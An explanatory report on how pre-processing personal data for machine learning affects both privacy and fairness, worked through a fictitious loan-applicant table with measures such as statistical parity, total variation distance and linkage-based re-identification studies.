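# Preparing personal data for machine learning: when the same steps protect privacy and reduce bias, and when they conflict

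## Personal data, privacy harms and bias in training data

Pre-processing means changing a data set before training a model on it. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rules from examples. When the examples are records of people, such as past loan applicants, patients or job candidates, the data or the trained model may reveal facts about those people, and the model may repeat past unfairness in new decisions. Curators, the people who assemble and release data sets, address both problems in much the same ways, by dropping columns, making values coarser, deleting or repeating rows, correcting labels and adding noise. The same operation sometimes helps with both problems and sometimes helps with one while making the other worse.

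### A table of loan applicants

The table is fictitious. A bank has records of 1,000 past loan applicants, showing each applicant's sex, postcode (X or Y) and whether loan officers approved the application. The officers approved 300 of the 600 men and 100 of the 400 women. Most of the men live in X and most of the women live in Y. Within each sex, approval does not depend on postcode.

| | Postcode X | Postcode Y | Both |
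|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 480 (240 approved) | 120 (60 approved) | 600 (300 approved) |
| Women | 80 (20 approved) | 320 (80 approved) | 400 (100 approved) |
| All | 560 (260 approved) | 440 (140 approved) | 1,000 (400 approved) |

The bank wants to train a model on these records and let it judge new applicants. The past decision is the label, the value the model learns to predict. Sex and postcode are features, the inputs it uses to make the prediction. Such a sharp split between the sexes by postcode would be unusual in real life. Wang (2025) notes in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that neighbourhoods in the United States often divide by race but not by gender. The two rows could instead represent two ethnic groups, and the arithmetic would be the same.

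### Which data are personal

Chapter I of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The means of identifying someone include names, identification numbers, location data and online identifiers, as well as physical, genetic, economic or cultural characteristics.

The term "identifiable" is difficult to interpret. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) define identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that someone could treat them differently. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's national regulators, has put the guidelines out for consultation. Under this definition, a person can be identified without a name. For example, many people on a street under live CCTV may be wearing black suits and many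 may be walking dogs, but if only one person is doing both, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" identifies that individual.

A name or social security number is a direct identifier because it identifies one person by itself. The suit and the dog work like quasi-identifiers, attributes that identify nobody alone but can do so in combination. In tables, the usual quasi-identifiers are postcode, birth date and sex. The loan table has only postcode and sex, and its smallest group, the women in X, has 80 members, so no row stands out. If the bank added dates of birth, nearly all of those 80 women would have a unique one, because forty years contain about 14,600 possible dates.

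Deleting names therefore does not always make data anonymous. The European Commission says that de-identified, encrypted or pseudonymised data (with names replaced by codes, for instance) remain personal if they can still be used to re-identify someone, and that true anonymisation must be irreversible. The EDPB's test is slightly less strict, requiring the likelihood of identification to be insignificant in practice but not zero. That likelihood can differ between holders, so a hospital that knows its patients may hold personal data while an independent institute that receives an extract holds anonymous data. The definition of personal data has also been debated as part of the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend the GDPR and other digital laws. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments had agreed to keep the existing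 wording in their negotiating position.

### Protected, confidential, "sensitive"

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which people should not face discrimination. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) includes all socially salient attributes explicitly named as prohibited grounds in anti-discrimination or human rights instruments. The list varies by country. Wang mentions caste in India, HIV status in South Africa and political opinion in New Zealand, and adds that the main US statute on age discrimination in employment covers only people above 40.

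A confidential attribute is a value that an outsider should not learn about a person, such as a salary or a diagnosis. Some confidential attributes are also protected, as religion often is. In the loan table, sex is both a protected attribute and a quasi-identifier, but it is hardly confidential. Most applicants would want a loan refusal kept private, so it is confidential even though it is not a protected attribute.

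Privacy and fairness researchers both use the term "sensitive attribute", but they can mean different things by it, which causes confusion. *Awareness in Practice* (2019), a fairness paper, uses "sensitive attribute data" for details of membership in the classes that US civil rights law protects. In *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (2023), a "sensitive" attribute reveals private information, so curators should obfuscate it, while a "protected" attribute is open to discriminatory use. Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023) make the same distinction in a footnote to *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, but then treat every protected attribute as sensitive, though not every sensitive attribute as protected. In *SoK*, a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) use "sensitive"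 for race and gender when they write about fairness, and for whatever a model might leak about its training data when they write about privacy.

Advice to "remove the sensitive attribute" would lead a fairness researcher to delete sex from the loan table and a privacy researcher to delete or scramble the loan decision. This report therefore calls attributes like sex "protected" and attributes like the loan decision "confidential", whatever term a cited paper uses.

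### How data give people away

Re-identification links an unnamed record to the person it describes. The EDPB imagines a controller who removes the direct identifiers from an app's location data but keeps a 24-hour track for each user. One track places a phone in the same residential building every weekday night and in the same commercial building from nine to five. The track therefore reveals a home address and a work address, a combination few people share with anyone else.

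In attribute inference, someone works out a hidden value. In another of the EDPB's examples, this takes only subtraction. A company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report mentions that there are six engineers, and that the five in the Product Engineering team earn €480,000 between them. The sixth engineer therefore earns €70,000, although neither document contained an individual salary.

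Membership inference means finding out whether a person's record was in a data set. If someone can tell that Alex's record was in a supposedly anonymous data set about a rowing club, they learn that Alex belongs to the club. Ferry and colleagues define the attack on a trained model as trying to infer whether given examples were in its training set. A successful attack on the bank's model would show that a certain person once asked the bank for money.

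Any useful model lets its owner draw conclusions about people, so it matters which conclusions count as a harm. Suppose the bank finds in anonymised records that applicants with certain attributes tend not to repay, and applies this to a new applicant who was never in the data. The EDPB does not count this against the anonymity of the records, since the inference rests on a general pattern. For doubtful cases, it suggests producing the data again without the person's record and checking whether the inference still works. If it does, it did not depend on that person. Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, is a mathematical version of this comparison. Older guarantees, such as k-anonymity and t-closeness, apply to the table itself. k-anonymity requires each record to share its quasi-identifier values with at least k-1 others,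 and t-closeness requires the distribution of sensitive values within each such group to be close to their distribution in the whole table.

The legal question depends partly on how much effort these attacks take, and that effort is falling. The EDPB observes that most documented techniques already run on ordinary hardware in a reasonable time. It expects AI agents to reduce the effort further, including by making scattered public information easier to gather.

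### How bias gets into the records

Labels often come from past decisions, which can be biased. Suppose that half of the 400 women in the loan table would have repaid, the same share as among the men. Then 200 women deserved a loan, but the officers approved only 100. The other 100 are labelled "refused", and nothing in their rows distinguishes them from bad risks. A model that fits these labels well learns that being a woman, or having any trait correlated with it, lowers an applicant's chances. Collecting more records of the same kind does not correct this. Repayment data will not reveal the mistake either, because the refused applicants had no loan to repay.

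Having too few records of a group causes a different problem, which can arise even when every label is right. Of the 560 people in postcode X, only 80 are women. If the model has no column for sex, its best estimate of the approval rate in X is 260 out of 560, or 46%. That is close to the men's rate of 50% and far from the women's 25%, because the men outnumber the women six to one and training usually minimises the average error over all rows. Here the estimate is too high for the women, but in another table it could be too low. Giving the model the column for sex removes this error but leaves a smaller one, because the women's rate is estimated from only 80 records. Its standard error is almost 5 percentage points, against a little over 2 for the rate of the 480 men.

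A proxy is an attribute from which someone can partly guess a protected one. In the example, guessing "man" for everybody in X and "woman" for everybody in Y is right for 800 of the 1,000 people. Without the postcode, the best guess is "man" every time, which is right for 600. Wang describes a standard method that researchers use to estimate a person's race from surname and address when their data has no race column. Details in a photo can also be proxies. Shaham, Hajisafi and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that ornaments, background and facial features can disclose a person's religion, location or race.

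### Measuring unfairness

Write $A$ for the protected attribute, $Y$ for the label (1 for approval) and $\hat Y$ for the model's decision. The statistical parity gap is the difference between the groups in the share of people who get the favourable decision:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=\text{man}) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=\text{woman}).$$

For the loan officers' own decisions, the difference is 50% minus 25%, or 25 percentage points. Some authors instead report the ratio of the two shares and call it disparate impact. Here it is 0.5, where 1 means parity.

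The equalised odds gap takes the label into account. The true positive rate is the share of people with $Y=1$ whom the model approves, and the false positive rate is the share of people with $Y=0$ whom it approves. The gap is a pair of differences, one for each value of $y$:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=\text{man}) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=\text{woman}), \qquad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

When both are zero the model satisfies equalised odds. Researchers who look only at the true positive rates speak of equal opportunity.

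*Survey on Fairness Notions and Related Tensions* (Alves, Bernier and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy hiring example with seven men and five women. The model accepts four of the men (57%) and two of the women (40%), a statistical parity gap of 17 percentage points. Five men and three women have the label "hired". The model accepts three of those men and one of those women, so its true positive rate is 60% for men and 33% for women. Its false positive rate is 50% for both sexes, so the equalised odds gap comes entirely from the model rejecting a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men.

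The two measures can give very different results. A model that copies the bank's past decisions without error has an equalised odds gap of zero, but its statistical parity gap is still 25 points. If the labels are unjust, the model reproduces the injustice and still satisfies equalised odds. In this table, both gaps can be zero only if the model's decisions are unrelated to the labels. Let $t$ be the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the same for men and women. Half of the men and a quarter of the women have the label "approved", so the model approves $0.5t+0.5f$ of the men and $0.25t+0.75f$ of the women. These are equal only if $t=f$, which means that the model approves people the officers had turned down just as often as people they had accepted. Alves and colleagues list other notions of fairness that cannot be satisfied together, and conclude that practitioners have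 to choose. That choice depends largely on whether they trust the labels.

Individual fairness sets groups aside and requires that similar people get similar treatment. Ferry and colleagues describe it as a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast the output may change as the input changes:

$$|s(x)-s(x')| \le L \cdot d(x,x').$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for applicant $x$, $d$ measures how different two applicants are in the respects that matter, and $L$ is a constant. If sex should not matter for a loan, the distance between a man and a woman in postcode X is zero, based on the table alone, so their scores must be equal. A model that scored applicants by past approval rates would give the man 0.50 and the woman 0.25, which violates the condition for every value of $L$.

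The condition's weakness is that somebody has to choose $d$. Suppose the bank decides that postcode is a relevant difference, and approves everyone in X and nobody in Y. A man and a woman from the same postcode get the same answer, so the condition holds with $d=1$ between postcodes and $L=1$. Yet the bank approves 80% of the men and 20% of the women.

### Why curators change the data

Engineers can try to reduce bias at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data but not the learning algorithm. The bank might, for example, give more weight to the records of approved women. In-processing changes the algorithm, for example by adding a penalty for the statistical parity gap to the quantity that training minimises. Post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model, for example by setting a lower pass mark for women.

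Pre-processing is practical for curators because it produces another data set, which any model can train on. A hospital or statistical office that releases records often has no say in what others build with them, so it can change only the data. It can also check its work without inspecting any model, by comparing the old and new tables to see which rows, values or weights differ.

How much that inspection reveals depends on the method. Weights and corrected labels are easy to read, but Ferry and colleagues warn that pre-processing methods for fairness usually transform the input features in complex ways that damage their original meaning. If the bank replaced postcode and income with a few computed numbers, an auditor could confirm that the columns had changed but would struggle to explain what the new numbers represented.

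## Why one change to the data can serve both goals

An outsider can guess an applicant's sex from features that are more common in one sex than the other. A model without a column for sex can treat men and women differently only through those same features. So if the bank makes the two groups' features more alike, it provably limits both the guessing and the unequal treatment.

### One distance, two limits

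Let $p(x)$ be the share of men whose features take the value $x$, and $q(x)$ the share of women. The total variation distance between the groups is half the sum of the differences:

$$d = \tfrac12 \sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|.$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no value occurs in both groups. In the loan table, 80% of the men and 20% of the women live in postcode X, so $d = \tfrac12(0.6+0.6) = 0.6$. (This $d$ compares two groups. The $d(x,x')$ in the definition of individual fairness compares two people.)

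For any set $S$ of feature values, let $P(S)$ and $Q(S)$ be the shares of men and women whose features fall in it. Then $P(S)-Q(S)$ is at most $d$. Each group's shares add up to 1, so the differences $p(x)-q(x)$ add up to zero. The positive differences therefore have the same total size as the negative ones, and that total is $d$. The difference $P(S)-Q(S)$ reaches this maximum when $S$ contains every value $x$ with a positive difference and none with a negative one.

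**Guessing.** An outsider guesses "man" whenever the features fall in $S$. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of men and the share of women whom the outsider guesses correctly:

$$\tfrac12\big[P(S) + 1 - Q(S)\big] = \tfrac12\big[1 + P(S)-Q(S)\big] \le \frac{1+d}{2}.$$

**Deciding.** If a model approves everyone whose features fall in a set $T$, its statistical parity gap is $P(T)-Q(T)$, which is at most $d$. Swapping the groups gives the same limit for a gap in the women's favour. A model that approves people with some probability between 0 and 1 cannot exceed the limit either, because its gap includes only a fraction of each difference between $P$ and $Q$.

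For postcode, the earlier example of guessing sex from postcode reaches the 80% limit, and the example of approving everyone in X and nobody in Y reaches the 60-point limit. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) proves the second limit from the first by using the model's decisions to guess sex. If a model approves men more often, an outsider can guess "man" for everyone it approves and "woman" for everyone else, so a large gap always implies a good guess. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) gives the largest possible gap as 1 minus twice the lowest balanced error, here $1 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$.

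An actual model may stay far below these limits. If the bank approved applicants at random at their postcode's past approval rate (46% in X, 32% in Y), it would approve 44% of the men and 35% of the women, a gap of 9 points. If it could fund only 400 loans and gave them all to applicants in X, the higher-scoring postcode, it would approve 57% of the men and 14% of the women. That 43-point gap is larger than the 25-point gap in the officers' decisions, even though the model's data doesn't include sex.

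If some change to the records left 60% of the men and 40% of the women in X, the distance would be 0.2, the best balanced accuracy 60% and the largest possible gap 20 points. Nothing that anyone later computes from these features alone can raise the distance, because every set of computed values corresponds to a set of original ones. The argument is therefore useful to a curator who cannot know what models others will train. In *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024), the curator sets a maximum distance and then looks for the transformed data that predict the label best within that limit.

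A lower ceiling on the gap does not guarantee that a particular model's gap will shrink, and it guarantees even less about other measures of fairness. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) compares how easily a classifier can tell the two labels apart in each group. For normally distributed features, it proves that privacy noise can worsen fairness, leave it unchanged or improve it, depending on the data.

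### Where the argument comes from

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) takes its motivating example from online advertising. According to a newspaper report, a tracking network sorted web visitors into 66 market segments, and a credit card company used the segments to choose which card to show. The paper proposes individual fairness as the rule for such a system. It also defines statistical parity using the total variation distance between the outcome distributions of two groups. When this distance is small, members of the two groups are about equally likely to see any outcome, and the outcome reveals almost nothing about which group a person belongs to.

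Individual fairness alone does not make $d$ small. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap it permits is the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the least total movement needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Here, that means moving 60% of the men from postcode X to postcode Y. If the bank sets the distance between the postcodes at 1, the permitted gap is 60 points, and if it sets the distance at 0.5, the permitted gap is 30.

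The paper also shows that differential privacy is a special case of individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar outcomes. In this case, databases take the place of people, and the distance between two databases is epsilon times the number of records in which they differ. The requirement then becomes that similar databases give similar outputs, which is the guarantee of differential privacy. However, meeting one guarantee does not necessarily mean meeting the other. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) points out that a differentially private model can still let someone work out protected attributes from patterns in the population.

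Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, came to the guessing test from US employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that selected workers by intelligence tests and school diplomas, because both correlated strongly with race. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule of thumb, a selection process is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. Feldman and colleagues asked whether an auditor could rule out such a disparity from the data alone, without seeing the employer's algorithm, and proposed trying to predict the protected attribute from the other columns.

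Suppose a model approves a share $\beta$ of the women and breaks the 80% rule. It then approves at least $1.25\beta$ of the men, so the gap is at least $0.25\beta$, and someone who guesses sex from its decisions has a balanced error of at most $\tfrac12-\beta/8$. If the best possible guess from the model's input columns has a higher balanced error than that, no model that uses those columns and approves that share of women can break the rule. The officers' $\beta$ is 25%, so the threshold is 46.9%. Guessing sex from postcode has a balanced error of 20%, which is below the threshold, so the loan table fails the test. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) extends the result from 80% to any ratio.

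Feldman and colleagues tried the test on firefighters' promotion exams, German credit records and US income data, using three kinds of classifier. A few of the data sets that passed still led to ratios slightly below 80%. The test is weak when $\beta$ is small. If a firm selects 1% of the women, the threshold is 49.9%, which is almost the same as coin-tossing. Feldman and colleagues note that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group whom it does not intend to hire.

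### Finding the best guesser

The proof concerns the best possible guesser, but any real test uses a particular one, which may be less accurate. If a curator trains a classifier to predict sex and it reaches a balanced accuracy of 55%, then $d$ is at least 0.1, but it could be much higher. Many methods for removing a protected attribute rely on this kind of test, because they train the data transformation against a guesser until the guesser fails. Balunović and colleagues ran such a method 100 times on simple artificial data, and it rarely stopped an outsider from guessing the group better than chance. Their own method uses invertible transformations, for which they can calculate how likely each value is in each group. The best guesser picks the group in which the value is more likely. The accuracy they calculate for this guesser is exact only if their estimate of the original distributions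 is right.

McNamara and colleagues observe that a company interested only in accurate predictions has an incentive to test with a weak guesser, so that the data look fair. Feldman and colleagues say an auditor benefits from a classifier good enough to find subtle proxies, because it makes the test more sensitive.

Checking one column at a time is not enough, because columns can reveal sex in combination. For example, the answers in two yes/no columns might always agree for men and always differ for women, with "yes" in half of the rows of each column for both sexes. Each column alone would have a distance of 0 between men and women, but the two together would reveal everyone's sex. Feldman and colleagues repair numerical columns one by one, so their proof covers single columns but not combinations of them.

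Some curators use another measure of dependence instead of $d$. Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, warn against mutual information, which measures in bits how much can be learned about one variable from another. In the loan table, the mutual information between postcode and sex is 0.27 bits. If only 10 of the 1,000 applicants were women, but each sex were split between the postcodes as before, $d$ would still be 0.6 while the mutual information would fall to about 0.01 bits. The figure would be low because there were so few women, and a model could still treat them just as badly.

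A limit based on another measure must therefore account for group size. *FairSplit* (2026) bounds the parity gap by a constant times the square root of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence that is easier to compute during training. The constant is 2.9 for groups of 60% and 40%, and 14.9 for groups of 95% and 5%. McNamara and colleagues base their bound on entropy, the uncertainty about a person's sex that remains once the features are known. Their bound for postcode is 68 points, somewhat looser than the true 60, but it is less sensitive to errors in estimating the probabilities.

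### Outsiders and decision rules

Privacy requires keeping facts from outsiders and fairness requires keeping them from influencing decisions, so it is possible to achieve one without the other. A bank that shares its table of applicants with nobody protects them from outsiders, but it can still train a model that uses their sex. Another bank might publish a table that includes sex, so that researchers can audit it, but leave that column out of its own model.

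The two goals coincide when the data are hidden from the same party that makes the decisions. In the arrangement McNamara and colleagues describe, a credit bureau cleans the data, a bank trains on the cleaned version, and a government regulator checks the bureau's guarantee. Madras and colleagues also separate the data owner from the buyer, and they distinguish a buyer who wants to discriminate from one who cares only about accurate predictions. A limit that holds for the buyer who wants to discriminate also holds for the other. In both arrangements, the limit assumes that the buyer has no other source of information. If the bank also sees applicants' first names, the calculation has to include them as features, and $d$ would be close to 1.

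If an outsider sees only the decisions, the same formula applies with the parity gap in place of $d$, as Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) show in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*. There are only four ways to turn a yes/no decision into a guess about sex: always "man", always "woman", "man" for yes and "woman" for no, or the reverse. The first two have a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the better of the other two has a balanced accuracy of (1 + gap)/2. The loan officers' decisions have a gap of 25 points, so the best guess has a balanced accuracy of 62.5%.

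Aalmoes and colleagues tested this on census, criminal justice and medical records and on photographs of faces. Their models did not receive race or sex as inputs, but an attack on the models' scores identified sex with a balanced accuracy of 68% on the census data and 79% on the photographs. When they trained the models for statistical parity, the attack's balanced accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. This also held when the attacker was trained on census data from other US states and the model on Alabama's. The models' own accuracy fell by 15% on the census data and by 5% on the medical data. Aalmoes and colleagues reached parity by changing the training, but the formula depends only on the outputs, so it holds however the bank reaches parity.

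### What a small distance leaves exposed

A record can still be re-identified when the distance for sex is 0. If men's and women's salaries had the same distribution, salary would reveal nothing about sex, but a payroll clerk could still recognize a person by a salary exact to the cent and read the loan decision in the same row. The loan table has the opposite problem, because no row stands out but $d$ is 0.6. A curator who wants both kinds of protection has to check for each separately.

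The argument also does not cover membership inference, which is working out whose records a model was trained on, and some fairness methods make this easier. Aalmoes and colleagues cite work by Chang and Shokri, who found that building fairness constraints into training increased overfitting, meaning that the model fit the peculiarities of individual training records. This made membership inference easier, especially for minority subgroups, probably because a model that must perform equally well on a small group fits its few records more closely. In their survey, Ferry and colleagues report that fairness and privacy sometimes support each other and sometimes conflict, and that minority groups often face higher privacy risks to begin with. For example, methods that explain a model by showing influential training records are more likely to expose outliers and members of minorities.

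$d$ is an average over whole groups, so it also may not show what happens to a few people. Suppose men and women in the table differed only in that 12 of the 600 men, and none of the women, held a certain professional licence. The distance would be 0.02, the best balanced accuracy 51% and the largest gap 2 points. But anyone with the licence would certainly be a man, and a model that approved only licence holders would approve no women. McNamara and colleagues prove that the ratio in the 80% rule depends on how strongly the most revealing feature value indicates one group. For postcode, someone in X has an 86% probability of being a man, and the women's approval rate could fall to a quarter of the men's. t-closeness is stricter than $d$ in this respect because it applies a limit to each set of look-alike records.

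Parity for a group can also fail to protect its subgroups. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser who is barred from singling out people with HIV but is mainly interested in those who have AIDS. With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 people with HIV, of whom 30 have AIDS, and 10,000 people without HIV. A system assigns all 30 people with AIDS and 3,000 of the people without HIV to the same market segment. The segment contains 30% of each group, so parity for HIV status is exact and being in the segment reveals nothing about whether someone has HIV. Yet it contains everyone with AIDS, so an advertiser who refuses to deal with the segment excludes them all. Dwork and colleagues conclude that statistical parity is a poor way to hide sensitive information in targeted advertising. Measuring the distance for the subgroup as well would detect the problem, but this requires knowing in advance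 which subgroups matter.

### Equalised odds and accuracy

The limit that $d$ places on the parity gap does not apply to equalised odds. Madras and colleagues give a similar bound for equalised odds, but it uses two other distances, one among people labelled "approved" and one among people labelled "refused". Both happen to be 0.6 in the loan table, but in other tables they can be large while $d$ is 0. For example, a table could have a column for full-time work in place of postcode, with half of the men and half of the women working full time, so that $d$ is 0. In this table, the officers approved half of the men who worked full time and half of the men who did not, but all 100 of the women they approved worked full time. A model that approves everyone with a full-time job approves half of each sex, so its parity gap is zero. However, its true positive rate is 100% for women and 50% for men,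 and its false positive rate is 33% for women and 50% for men.

Equalised odds can also require information that parity removes. If the bank trusts its labels, it wants a model that approves people labelled "approved" more often than people labelled "refused". If the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 20% for both sexes, then with the table's label rates the model approves 50% of the men and 35% of the women. It needs features with a distance of at least 0.15 between the sexes, and an outsider who sees its decisions can guess sex with a balanced accuracy of 57.5%. Aalmoes and colleagues prove in general what the earlier calculation showed for the loan table: under equalised odds, the guess falls to chance only if the labels do not depend on the protected attribute or the decisions do not depend on the labels. They found the first condition in none of the data sets they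 checked, so equalised odds reduces the leak but does not eliminate it.

Parity reduces accuracy whenever the groups' label rates differ. If the model approves a share $r$ of both sexes, it makes errors on at least $|0.5-r|$ of the men and $|0.25-r|$ of the women, and these error rates add up to at least 25 percentage points whatever $r$ is. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves bounds of this kind for every transformation of the features and every model trained on the result.

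When two groups have equal label rates, removing the differences between their data may not make the labels harder to predict. Balunović and colleagues construct two groups whose data are mirror images of each other. Flipping the sign of one group's values makes the groups identical and leaves the labels as easy to predict as before.

Feldman and colleagues measured how much accuracy their repair loses on real data. The repair replaces each value with the one at the same rank in a distribution midway between the groups' distributions. In their illustration, a man with a test score of 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, and both receive 625. People keep their order within each group, but their group can no longer be inferred from the score. On US income data, a full repair for sex lowered the average accuracy over the two labels from about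 74% to 72%. On German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, it fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than chance. A partial repair, which moves each value only some of the way, gives results in between.

Feldman and colleagues reply that such a loss of accuracy may be welcome if the old accuracy came from correctly predicting discriminatory decisions.

### Biased labels

That reply works for differences between the groups, but biased labels can also distort decisions within a group. Suppose that part-time work has no bearing on repayment, and that the officers in the last example were prejudiced against women who worked part time. In the combined data, they approved 50% of the full-time workers and 30% of the part-time workers. A model trained on these labels learns to favor full-time workers. Nobody can guess sex from the column, and the model approves men and women equally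 often, but it still puts women who work part time at a disadvantage, and now does the same to men who work part time.

McNamara and colleagues note that parity may suit such cases better than label-based measures. Parity protects each group's overall approval rate, but it does not ensure that the right people within the group benefit. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that satisfies parity while deliberately selecting unqualified members of a protected group, so that their later failure seems to justify discrimination.

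Curators could correct the labels as well as the features, but the methods of Feldman and colleagues and of McNamara and colleagues leave the labels unchanged. McNamara and colleagues argue that a bank interested in accurate predictions has no incentive to predict labels that someone else has altered. Feldman and colleagues keep the original labels so that models can still predict them as well as possible. Both reasons are weak when the labels result from discrimination, because predicting them accurately then partly means repeating that discrimination.

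## Removing identifiers and protected attributes

Deleting columns is the simplest change a curator can make, but "removing the sensitive data" can mean different things. A hospital deletes names and patient numbers so that outsiders cannot tell whose record they are reading. A bank deletes the column for sex so that its model cannot use it, and may also delete postcode, which could act as a proxy for sex. These deletions affect privacy and bias differently, and a curator who has made one may still need the others.

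### Names and numbers

Deleting names protects people only as long as no other table lists the same people by name. Sweeney (2000) showed in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* how cheaply an outsider could get such a table. At the time, 44 US states required the collection of hospital data, and the records often gave a patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex but no name. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three details with each voter's name and address. Joining the two tables on those details, which is called linkage, can put names to diagnoses.

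Linkage works when few people share a combination of values. Cambridge had 54,805 voters but 365,000 possible combinations of ZIP code, sex and birth date, counting five ZIP codes, two sexes and a hundred years of birth dates. Using the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that these three values were enough to single out 87% of people in the United States.

That famous figure is probably too high. Golle (2006) repeated the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not fully explain the difference, but suspected the coarse age bands in the 1990 data.

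The calculation is short. Suppose that $n$ people of the same sex and birth year live in one ZIP code, and that birthdays fall evenly over the year. The chance that nobody else in the group shares a given person's birthday is

$$\left(\tfrac{364}{365}\right)^{n-1}.$$

Golle found that people under 50 share their ZIP code, sex and birth year with a median group of 200 people. In a group that size, a person has a 58% chance of being the only one with their birthday. Deleting sex from the table roughly doubles the group to 400 and lowers the chance to 33%, so deleting a protected attribute adds some privacy. Replacing the birth date with the birth year adds far more, because ZIP code, sex and birth year together single out only 0.2% of the population.

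An outsider who finds one matching record may still have the wrong person. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, re-examined Sweeney's best-known match, the medical records of the Massachusetts governor William Weld. They estimated a 58% chance that Weld was unique and a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right record. The second figure is higher because a match can be correct by chance even when two or three people share the same attributes. If the records had included Weld's number of children, the match would have been 99.8% certain. They also estimated that an outsider with 15 demographic attributes could correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any data set.

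*Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier on Security, 2013) reports that Sweeney also tested linkage on volunteers in a genome project. Of about 579 people who had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, Sweeney's team named 241, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of the names, allowing for nicknames. The 42% rate is below both estimates of uniqueness, presumably because voter lists and other public records leave many people out.

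Identifiers are even harder to remove from search logs and free text, because they are not confined to a separate column. The European Commission has drawn up measures for anonymising Google search data under the Digital Markets Act. They would delete a query containing a name, address or telephone number only if fewer than 50 users had issued it within 13 months. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) re-identified individuals and linked their searches despite these measures. Language models also reduce the effort needed to re-identify people. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model identified 9 of 33 scientists from anonymised interviews.

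Deleting names also helps a little with bias, because names are a strong proxy for sex and ethnicity and are no reason to grant or refuse a loan. But the loan table never had a column for names, and its model still has information about sex.

### The protected attribute

In fairness research, "fairness through unawareness" means withholding the protected attribute from a model and expecting fair decisions to follow. The loan table shows how well this works for the bank. Suppose the model scores each applicant by the past approval rate of similar applicants, and the bank approves everyone with a score of at least 0.4. The last column gives the model's balanced accuracy in predicting the officers' decisions.

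| Columns the model sees | Average score, men | Average score, women | Men approved | Women approved | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and postcode | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Postcode only | 0.435 | 0.347 | 80% | 20% | 57.5% |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With sex in the data, the cut-off turns a 25-point difference in past approval rates into a 100-point gap, so the model treats women much worse than the loan officers did. Deleting sex reduces the gap to 60 points, the largest that postcode alone can produce. Men's and women's average scores are now only 9 points apart, but everyone in X scores above the cut-off and everyone in Y scores below it. At a cut-off of 0.3, both postcodes would pass and the gap would be zero. A curator who releases the table without sex cannot control which cut-off a lender picks.

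The deletion also redistributes the errors, because women in X now get 0.46, the score of a mostly male postcode, and men in Y get 0.32. If the officers were prejudiced and women repay as reliably as men, the 80 women in X benefit. The 320 women in Y still get no loan. Neither do the 120 men there, who lose out because most of their neighbours are women.

Deleting the sex column does little to protect privacy here, because an outsider can still guess sex from postcode. An outsider who knows that a certain woman from Y is in the table would estimate a 75% chance that the officers refused her if the table includes sex, and 68% if it does not.

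Real data often contain better proxies than this postcode. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained classifiers to predict a protected attribute from the other features and measured their AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult, a widely used set of US income records, and 0.998 for sex in a collection of chest X-rays. It was only 0.68 for ethnicity in Folktables, a newer set of US census records.

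Some proxies are easy to spot. The Adult dataset's relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife", which *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) flags as proxies for male and female. Others are less obvious. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Redacting text has similar limits. According to *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), automatic redaction removes much of the racial information from police reports, but a prosecutor may still guess a suspect's race from the area the case comes from.

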